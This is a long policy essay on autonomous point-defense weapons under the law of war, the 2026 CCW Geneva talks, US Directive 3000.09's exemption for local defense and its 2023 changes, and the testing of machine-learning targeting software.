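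An earlier dispute over Turkey's Kargu-2 drone in Libya involved a similar gap in the evidence. According to Just Security, a 2021 UN report described Kargu-2s attacking retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputed this.

If CSIS is right about the later V2Us, they meet none of the five conditions. Their software can reportedly recognize human activity as well as vehicles, so the target may be a person. They attack over a wide area and don't have to act within seconds, and nobody can call them back. Russia probably removed the modem so that Ukraine would have no control signal to jam, which is also a practical argument for Harpy's autonomy.

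## Munitions rather than people: the legal and moral condition

Proposals to limit autonomous weapons often treat a machine that attacks missiles or radars differently from one that attacks people. The law of war distinguishes between targets somewhat differently. It protects civilians and soldiers who have surrendered or can no longer fight, but it lets an army attack other enemy soldiers as well as enemy equipment. The case for limiting machines to attacking objects therefore rests partly on how easily the legal rules apply to an incoming missile, and partly on a moral claim about who may decide to kill someone.

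### Three legal rules and the easiest target

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the rule of distinction, armies may aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

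The United States and Israel never joined the Protocol, but both accept distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

Firing on an incoming missile satisfies these rules about as easily as any attack can. The missile is a weapon, so it is a military objective by its nature. It has no crew, so there is nobody aboard to kill or to surrender, and any harm to civilians comes from debris or stray rounds. Nearly all of the legal difficulty lies in verifying that the object is a missile. The crew of USS Vincennes destroyed an airliner that they had mistaken for an attacking F-14. They could lawfully have destroyed an attacking F-14, so the legal question is whether they had done everything feasible to check what the aircraft was.

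Which precautions are legally "feasible" depends partly on the time available. A crew with five seconds can check less than a crew with three minutes. But before an attack, officers can set speed and height limits, block out safe arcs, and test their rules against local air traffic with the weapons disabled, as Aegis crews do. A commander who skips those steps can't excuse a wrong shot by saying there was too little time during the attack.

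Other targets are harder, as the table shows.

| Target | What makes it a military objective | People at risk in a correct engagement | Could they surrender to an automatic weapon? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-ship missile | Nature | None aboard | No one to surrender |
| Hobby drone carrying a grenade | Use | None aboard | No one to surrender |
| Fighter jet | Nature | Crew | Only if the weapon could receive a radio message |
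| Fishing boat carrying armed men | Use | Everyone aboard | Only if the weapon could recognize a white flag |
| Air defense radar | Nature | Crew nearby | Perhaps, by switching it off |

A sensor can often identify what an object is from its shape, motion or signal. It is harder to tell how the object is being used, because a fishing boat looks the same whether the men aboard are fishing or preparing an attack.

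### Why defense makes no difference in law

Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A battery that shoots down a rocket is therefore carrying out an attack in the legal sense, and its commander must follow the same three rules as a pilot bombing a bridge. The rules also apply regardless of who started the war, so an aggressor's warship may use its gun against missiles on the same terms as a warship of the country it attacked.

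The article's third paragraph applies the Protocol's rules on attacks to fighting that may affect civilians on land, and otherwise leaves the law of war at sea and in the air unchanged. A Phalanx crew in mid-ocean therefore works mostly under customary naval law, which also requires the crew to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Iron Dome and C-RAM fire over towns and bases, so they fall more clearly under the Protocol's definition.

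So these rules do not require the purpose to be defense, though that condition may still be a useful practical guide. A ship's defenders fire close to their own position, where they can learn what traffic to expect, and they fire because something is approaching. An attacker who sends a weapon 300 km away usually knows less about what surrounds the target. But these are differences in knowledge, and an attacker with good knowledge would satisfy the law just as a defender would.

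Proportionality applies to a defensive shot because falling debris can kill civilians. Suppose that one in 50 rockets heading for a town would kill someone, and that debris kills someone in one in 1,000 interceptions. Each interception then prevents 0.02 deaths on average and causes 0.001. If the rocket is heading for an empty field, intercepting it prevents no deaths and may still cause 0.001. Iron Dome ignores such rockets, which saves money and also avoids this small danger to civilians.

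The legal comparison is less straightforward than this arithmetic because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, not against civilian lives saved. Protecting an air base is plainly a military advantage, while protecting a town is less obviously one, though destroying an enemy's weapon also weakens the attack. The people under the debris are often the defender's own citizens, but the Protocol's definition of a civilian doesn't depend on nationality.

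These rules barely address friendly fire, the most common kind of accident in this field. Distinction and proportionality protect civilians, but the weapons that hit USS Iwo Jima, USS Missouri, the British Tornado and the American F/A-18s in 2003 and 2024 were all fired by friendly forces. Navies and armies have strong reasons of their own to prevent such accidents, but a weapon can comply with the law of war and still seriously endanger its own side.

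### Machines that target machines

John Canning, an engineer at the US Navy's Dahlgren center, proposed in a 2006 briefing, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, that machines should target machines and people should target people. An armed robot could identify and destroy enemy weapons by itself, but a human operator would have to take over before it attacked a person. Canning wanted to solve a staffing problem, since a robot that needs its own full-time operator saves no labor. He cited automatic weapons already in service as precedents.

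His division was thus meant to permit more automation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses a similar one to restrict it. Since 2021 it has recommended that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon, those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. It would allow others under four kinds of limit:

- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
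- on the duration, area and scale of use
- on the situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians
- on supervision, so that a person can step in and switch the weapon off in time

The ICRC's *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) again recommends banning systems designed or used to target humans directly and limiting others to targeting objects that are military by nature.

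A Phalanx gun firing at missiles at sea would fit within these limits if its crew can intervene in time. Harpy would meet the limit on target type, because an air defense radar is military by nature, but its long unsupervised search would violate the others. The limit on target type would also rule out some point defense. A hobby drone becomes a military objective only through its use, so a turret that automatically fires at any small quadcopter would break the rule even if every one it hit was carrying a grenade. Ukraine's turrets would be more likely to comply when firing at Shaheds, which have no civilian use.

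The ICRC's position doesn't list defense as a condition either. It calls for human supervision and for limits on the area and duration of use, which cover most of what people usually mean when they call a weapon "defensive."

### The dignity argument

The case for Canning's division is partly practical, because machines are bad at recognizing surrender, injury or a civilian with a gun. Better sensors could in principle fix that, but the dignity argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Stop Killer Robots argues that killing a person requires a moral justification, and that no algorithm can recognize a human as a human being or understand what it means to end a life. A person killed by such a weapon dies because measurements matched a pattern, without anyone considering whether that person should die.

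The dignity argument does not apply to missiles, because they have no dignity to violate. This is the clearest moral reason for treating point defense separately.

An artillery crew shelling a trench 20 km away doesn't recognize the people in it as individuals, so if dignity requires someone to consider each victim, most modern warfare violates it. Supporters of the dignity argument can reply that an officer chose to shell that trench at that time, knowing that people were in it. On this version, the wrong arises when nobody decides on a particular attack, so the argument depends heavily on how much the officer who launches a weapon knows about what it will hit.

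The United States addressed the same point in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks. It said that machines are not moral agents and that people remain responsible when they use weapons with autonomous functions. If that is right, any decision to kill is made by the person who switched the algorithm on, not by the algorithm.

This is a good answer to the charge that nobody is responsible, but only a partial answer to the charge that nobody considered the victim. An officer who activates a weapon for 30 seconds against a group of soldiers in view has considered them about as much as the artillery officer did, but one who releases a weapon over a province for nine hours has approved only a description of the targets and can't know who will match it. The dignity argument is therefore strongest when a weapon operates over a large area for a long time. Even then, it applies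 to a weapon only if people are among its targets, and deciding whether they are is harder than Canning's slogan suggests.

### What the weapon selects and whom it kills

Fighter jets and patrol boats are objects, but they carry people who will probably die if the weapon works. Defenders of the condition can reply that it concerns what the weapon selects, not who may be harmed. The gun fires because an object is approaching at a certain speed, and it would fire even if nobody were aboard. The law already makes a similar distinction when it allows an attack on a munitions factory despite some expected harm to civilians nearby.

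The reply alone permits too much, because a rifle is also an object. Canning himself suggested that a robot could target the enemy's weapons and leave soldiers to decide whether to drop them. But a machine that fires at every rifle it detects will mostly shoot people holding rifles, and calling the rifle the target gives them little protection. The condition needs a test that can't be met just by relabeling the target.

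One such test is whether the attacker would still want to destroy the object if no one were near it. A missile clearly passes, and so does a radar, because an unattended radar can still guide missiles. A single rifle on the ground usually fails, because it is hardly worth attacking until someone picks it up. The test captures a real difference in what the attacker is trying to do, but a radar operator standing beside the antenna is in the same danger either way. The law permits the attack if the operator is a soldier, but if the operator is a civilian technician, the attacker may have to count that person when judging proportionality.

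A second test of a firing rule is the average number of people killed each time the weapon fires. This is the share of objects matching the rule that have people aboard, multiplied by the average number of people on those objects. The figures below are invented.

| What the rule selects | Matches with people aboard | People aboard each | Expected deaths per engagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sea-skimming missiles, with some friendly jets by mistake | 1 in 500 | 2 | 0.004 |
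| Fast inbound aircraft, counting only airliners hit by mistake | 1 in 10,000 | 290 | 0.029 |
| Fighter jets | All | 1 | 1 |
| Armed speedboats | All | 4 | 4 |

The first row is close to what people mean by a weapon that targets munitions. In the second row, mistakes that happen only once in 10,000 engagements still kill seven times as many people as the occasional downing of a friendly jet. The last two rules nominally target objects but kill people nearly every time.

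The two tests give different results for fighter jets. A jet would be worth destroying even if it were empty, so the jet is the real target, yet the engagement almost always kills the pilot. Someone who cares mainly about the law can accept this, because a military pilot is a lawful target. Under the dignity argument it is still wrong, because the pilot dies without anyone having considered the shot. It seems better to say that point defense against crewed aircraft falls outside the condition, and that a navy that allows it is relying on the danger to the ship as its justification.

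### How the Geneva talks treat defensive weapons

States have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 writing "elements" for a possible instrument and adopted its report on September 4, 2026.

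The report doesn't exempt defensive weapons as a class. Hours before its adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stated how the group understood the definition in paragraph 25. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and not adopted them. A gun that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention therefore counts even if it is used only to defend a ship. By the same logic, it would seem to count even while its crew is operating it in manual mode.

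Paragraph 25 excludes weapons that engage a "specific group of targets" chosen by the people carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. The chair explained that a category doesn't qualify if the system itself picks the objects within it. An anti-radiation missile fired at a known radar would probably fall outside the definition, but Phalanx would be covered because its crew chooses a class of fast, approaching objects and the computer picks from that class.

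Delegates had argued over this exception that week, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland called it a loophole because an operator's judgment about a target becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon operates. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", to make clear that a person must have determined each one. The chair kept the other word order but read it fairly narrowly.

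A dispute over the word "lethal" mattered just as much for point defense. In the same debate, South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" to the opening of paragraph 25. Those words could have been read to exclude a weapon that normally destroys only missiles. New Zealand objected that a use of such a weapon might only damage or destroy objects. The chair's emphasis on capability supports New Zealand's reading, and a Phalanx is capable of killing people.

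A gun that counts as an autonomous weapon falls under the report's provisions on human judgment and control, risk reduction and accountability. None of these provisions is binding by itself, and the classification doesn't make the gun unlawful.

The adopted wording on target types and limits is harder to establish. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported just after the meeting that the text was not yet public. The earlier versions all included such limits, however. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the group's report that year stated that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, listed limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. According to another United Nations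 transcript, the chair said on the day before adoption that one paragraph of the new draft was essentially in line with the 2023 language. He was discussing the measures on human control, where the earlier drafts had placed these limits.

The limits therefore probably survived in some form, but they are general. They call for states to limit target types without specifying which types to allow. A navy that restricts its gun to missiles and an army that restricts a loitering munition to radars have both limited their targets.

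Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to ethical considerations, predictability or reliability, and it covers only the law of war instead of all international law. The reference to ethical considerations was the most obvious place for the dignity argument.

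The drafts had also lacked the ban that matters most to that argument, a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. Article 36, a British campaign group, complained about the omission in 2025 in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The ICRC was still asking states to add the ban in August 2026, and nothing in the public accounts of the final session suggests that they did.

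Turkey made the most direct statement about self-defense. Before joining the consensus, it stated for the record that it interprets paragraph 36(d) as allowing autonomous functions within limits a person has authorized beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". It added that human control need not mean constant, direct control. This is one government's interpretation, but it matches how an Aegis captain uses doctrine statements, and it would leave existing point defense largely unaffected.

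### Two more years without a decision on legal force

The report went to the convention's Review Conference in November 2026. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favor of negotiating a binding instrument, including 70 parties to the convention, or 55 percent of its parties. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, put the number of states at around 100 by November and named the United States, Russia and Israel as the main opponents. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations.

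Austria told a preparatory meeting that another round of discussion would solve nothing. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said at the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Russia also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. China and Britain both wanted a further mandate by consensus, and neither called for a treaty in those statements.

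The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise. States will spend two years developing an instrument, and the expert group will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

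Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at around two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold campaigns for a treaty and relies partly on hallway talk, but his account of the result agrees with Nakamitsu's.

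Supporters of a treaty could also turn to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In October, 163 states there backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the three named opponents own or build most of the weapons in question, including Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot, Iron Dome, Trophy, Arena and Harpy.

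## The US exemption for local defense and the dispute over how far it extends

Without a treaty, each country sets its own rules for automatic fire. The American rules are unusually detailed and public. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), Directive 3000.09, required senior officials to approve autonomous weapons, except those defending a crewed ship, vehicle or base against sudden attack. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has a wider exemption.

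Neither version bans autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit even lethal ones, contrary to some news reports. The exemption therefore only determines which weapons can skip the senior review.

### What the senior review involves

Under the 2023 version, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to approve a weapon before formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman have to approve it again before troops can use it in operations.

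The reviewers check that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intends, and that it will otherwise stop or require an operator's input. They also check the test plans, the legal review and the risk to anything that isn't a target. Before the second approval, they confirm that operators understand the controls, that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways.

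The general standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require a human in the loop. A person has to assess the situation and decide to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself. An officer who knows the local air traffic and switches Phalanx to automatic has probably met that standard.

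Exempt weapons skip the senior review but still go through ordinary procurement, testing and legal review. The 2023 version calls for officials to document why a weapon is exempt. They can ask a working group for advice, but the senior reviewers don't have to confirm that the weapon is exempt.

Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review. They may engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security gives an example in which this distinction is hard to apply. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. At 40 km/h, a tank could be 13 km away by then, so the drones might have to search about 560 square kilometers for tanks that may not belong to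 the original formation. It is unclear whether the drones would still be attacking targets an operator had selected.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. The 2012 policy did not allow the waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews of these weapons. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report waivers, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Exempt weapons need no waiver, so they would not appear in those reports.

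### How the exemption changed

Both versions require that an operator be able to stop an exempt weapon that fires by itself. The versions differ mainly in what the weapon may fire at and what it may protect.

| | 2012 | 2023 | Example of what the change admits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | Anything except humans | "Materiel targets" | Possibly a speedboat with gunmen aboard |
| Bases | Static defense of manned installations | Also networked defense by a weapon located elsewhere | A launcher 40 km from the air base it protects |
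| Crewed ships and vehicles | Onboard defense | Onboard or networked defense | A destroyer firing at a missile headed for a supply ship |
| Uncrewed ships and vehicles | Not covered | Covered | A gun on a robotic patrol boat firing at approaching drones |

The change in targets seems small. Under the older wording, a lawyer could argue that a gun that selects a boat full of gunmen is in effect selecting the gunmen. That argument is harder to make under the newer wording because a boat is materiel, but defenders of automatic fire could already have replied in 2012 that the gun selected the boat. Neither version settles whether a crewed fighter jet counts as an object.

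Networked defense is a larger change, though it fits how American forces already operated. Ships had been sharing radar measurements through the Cooperative Engagement Capability long before 2012. The exemption still refers to "local defense" but sets no maximum distance between the weapon and what it protects. On a plain reading, Golden Dome's planned orbital interceptors would need senior approval, because a whole country is neither an installation nor a platform, but officials might describe an interceptor that protects a missile base as networked defense of that base.

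The clause on uncrewed vehicles is the most permissive. For crewed ships and bases, the exemption covers only "local" defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The Department of Defense left out both limits for uncrewed vehicles, so a weapon protecting a robotic boat can qualify even if its operator has ten minutes to approve each shot.

The reason for accepting mistakes is also weaker when the defended boat has no crew. The threshold used for USS Stark was F / (F + M), where M is the harm from failing to stop an attack. If only deaths count and losing the boat would kill no one, M is zero, and the threshold rises to 100 percent whenever the target might have a person aboard. A military can reasonably value the boat and its mission too, but protecting them is a different justification from saving a crew.

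The clause also doesn't require the target to be an incoming weapon. If a drone over enemy territory destroyed a radar that was tracking it, officials could call this defending the drone, although the result would look much like a Harpy strike. The supervision requirement would still rule out the original Harpy, which nobody can stop after launch. It could also rule out a robotic boat that keeps firing by itself after jamming cuts its link, because its operator could no longer intervene.

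The five conditions show where the exemption became looser.

| Condition | 2012 | 2023, crewed ships and bases | 2023, uncrewed vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The target is an object | Mostly: humans excluded | Required | Required |
| The purpose is defense | Required | Required | Required |
| There is no time for approval | Partly: attack must be time-critical or a saturation attack | Same as 2012 | Not required |
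| Area and duration are narrow | Local area, no time limit | Wider area, no time limit | No specific limit |
| An operator can stop the weapon | Required | Required | Required |

The last condition requires that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is less demanding than it looks, because neither version defines an unacceptable level. The burst that hit USS Missouri was so short that an operator could hardly have stopped it in time.

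The Pentagon tightened some general rules in 2023. Weapons now have to finish engagements within an intended area as well as an intended time. A weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if engineers substantially change its algorithms or targets. But the Pentagon dropped a 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select new targets after losing contact. Dropping it may matter little, because a weapon intended to do so would count as autonomous anyway.

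### The 2026 doctrine and the overdue update

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to strike. Bloomberg News saw the unpublished document and described it in a June report that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans currently initiate them. It adds that faster warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

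The chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorize any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for following the law of war. But the chapter describes AI acting while a person watches, which is how automatic point defense already works, and extends that kind of supervision from firing a ship's gun to choosing what to attack.

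The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Phalanx selects and strikes targets by itself in automatic mode. The Pentagon's account is consistent with this only if officials don't count the gun's older, rule-based computer as AI, or don't consider its shots critical decisions.

On June 5, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

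The memorandum has no instructions about the exemption for local defense. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also for AI that people can monitor and correct. The Pentagon could satisfy both aims by shortening the senior review, widening the exemption, or keeping the present categories with tighter deadlines. Hegseth's September memorandum on counter-drone weapons left the rules on operational use unchanged, so it did not settle the matter.

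In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could endanger American and allied forces, and asked what protections would apply if the Pentagon shortened testing or limited operators' judgment. A 2023 law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain it. Lawmakers could therefore receive a new version before the public does.

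Small Wars Journal reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly to put the existing limits into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes proposed requirements that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the systems record how they selected targets. If enacted, these requirements would mean that operators must be able to stop autonomous weapons in general, not only those that skip the senior review.

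### British and Chinese policy

Britain has a looser standard and no comparable list of exemptions. In its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence called for human involvement suited to the context whenever a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. People can be involved by supervising the weapon or by setting its limits beforehand. A ship's gun easily fits that policy, but a weapon that searches for targets on its own for hours might also fit if someone set its limits.

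In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China described the weapons of concern as having five features, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they can learn to do things people did not expect. A supervised gun with fixed rules has neither of those two features, so it falls outside China's description. The American directive instead classifies such a gun as an autonomous weapon but exempts it from senior review.

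I think the American approach is clearer because it keeps the gun within the general rules on testing and human judgment. Its weakness is that people can argue for exempting more weapons, whereas under the Chinese definition a weapon that nobody can stop does not become acceptable just because it is defensive.

### A limit or a precedent

Supporters of the exemption can argue that its core requirements have not changed since 2012. Both versions of the directive require a defensive purpose, an operator who can intervene, and targets other than people. Scharre and Horowitz described the practice as very narrow in 2015, and Just Security argued in 2026 that the directive needs an update but not an overhaul.

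Critics see the accepted automatic defenses as a step toward fuller autonomy. Human Rights Watch described them this way in *Losing Humanity*, published two days before the 2012 directive. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in 2018 that militaries can create norms through the weapons they build and use, even when governments never openly agree on those norms. Bode and Watts later applied a similar argument to air defense.

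Adding networked defense to the exemption gives some support to both sides. Supporters can say that the Pentagon applied an old principle to better equipment, since a destroyer protecting a supply ship is still defending people from a missile. But American forces were sharing radar data before the exemption changed to cover automatic weapons that use it, which is the order Bode and Huelss would expect.

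The Pentagon's addition of uncrewed vehicles to the exemption is better evidence for the critics. The original exemption made sense because attacks could kill people before anyone had time to approve a shot. A weapon that protects an empty boat from a slow threat can now qualify too, even though no one aboard is in danger and a person would have time to approve the shot.

But one revision isn't enough to show a steady trend. The Pentagon also tightened some rules in 2023, and nothing in the directive requires the next revision to loosen the rules further. The evidence best supports the view that the requirements for a defensive purpose and supervision remain, while those on area and time have loosened. The limit on targets also formally remains, though neither version protects people aboard the objects a weapon may select.

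Another weakness of the limit is that the exemption depends on a weapon's intended use, not its past performance. Patriot missiles killed three friendly airmen in 2003, yet a supervised Patriot battery defending a base against ballistic missiles seems to fit the exemption. In a review, senior officials might have asked why the system's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were so broad. But the Army already knew about that fault and had not corrected it, so requiring more officials to approve the system would not necessarily have helped.

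### Whether old trust covers learned systems

The exemption does not treat software that learns from examples separately, so a gun that follows a speed rule and a gun that recognizes drones in camera images can both qualify. This matters because much of the case for trusting Phalanx depends on how easily testers can check its rule.

Suppose a base has an exempt turret that fires at small objects moving at certain speeds. Engineers replace the speed rule with a machine-learning classifier that recognizes more drones from camera images. The turret still protects the same base from the same kind of attack, and an operator can still stop it. Under the 2023 version, a weapon that never went through senior review can be modified without one as long as its intended use remains exempt. The new software would have to pass ordinary tests, but senior officials might never see it.

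To be 95 percent confident that the classifier makes fewer than one dangerous error in 1,000 encounters, testers need about 3,000 encounters without one. If engineers retrain the software every two weeks and retest each version, testers would need about 78,000 encounters a year. Recorded images make this easier, but they can't show how the classifier will react to a decoy that the enemy hasn't used yet.

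The directive requires further testing after a system changes, and it requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram AI systems with new data. Fast reprogramming helps defenders respond when the enemy changes its drones, but it also makes earlier test results less informative, especially if engineers don't know exactly what the software learned.

Fixed rules aren't always safer than learned software. Patriot's fixed criteria misclassified a Tornado jet as a missile, and a camera might distinguish a bird from a quadcopter when a speed rule can't. Militaries could eventually have reason to trust learned software more than the old rules, but it has to be tested separately, because successful trials of Phalanx provide almost no evidence about how often a camera misidentifies a bird.

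Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, raised a related concern in its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. According to NDTV, the company supplied AI to the Pentagon's classified networks but argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and wanted humans to make the final decision to use force. A general-purpose model has many more possible inputs than a gun's radar computer, so a test grid like the one for Phalanx could cover only a tiny part of them.

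The dispute raises the question of who decides whether the evidence is good enough, though it does not show how often such a model would choose the wrong target. Trump's memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable AI that American forces depend on. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command. Commanders have good reason not to let a supplier switch off their defenses during an attack. But a supplier may know about faults that commanders don't, so the military needs a way to learn about those faults before it fields the system.

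The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in that kind of oversight. Its October 2026 report drew on a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to an NPR story carried by KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, six officials had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

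These answers matter for weapons that use machine learning because a classifier can become less accurate when its surroundings change. But even if the 10 projects were a random sample, the true share with uncertain monitoring could plausibly be from 7 to 65 percent. Some projects were also at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The staffing figures are more direct evidence of weak support. In February, the group that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions.

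### From interception to choosing targets

Experience with point defense is even less useful for software that proposes whom or what to attack. A gun crew usually learns within seconds whether it hit a missile. After an air strike, investigators may take weeks to establish whether a building was a headquarters, and sometimes they never find out. Without reliable answers, developers can't measure the software's error rate or correct its mistakes.

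An incoming missile leaves a ship's crew little time to decide, but targeting software can itself create a shortage of time by suggesting targets faster than people can check them. If the software suggests 1,000 targets a day and a proper check takes 10 minutes, the military needs 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. With only three, each target gets less than a minute and a half. Unless the targets are about to attack, commanders can solve this by adding officers or accepting fewer suggestions.

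Software can also help people check targets without itself initiating attacks. Some specialists quoted in the Bloomberg report suggest using it to compare target data with public maps and flag discrepancies for a person to review. Such a system could be useful even if it missed many errors, as long as officers didn't treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target was correct.

Lawmakers have started to consider whether the directive should cover these earlier decisions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House defense bill would extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly proposes that the software count as a weapon system in its own right when it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to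 strike.

That change would make it harder to avoid review by dividing the work between several machines. If one program chooses a target and a separate missile flies to it, the missile alone may look semi-autonomous even though no person selected the target. Treating the whole chain as one weapon would make this clear. Software that plans attacks across a region would not qualify as local defense, so it would need senior approval if it could also launch them by itself.
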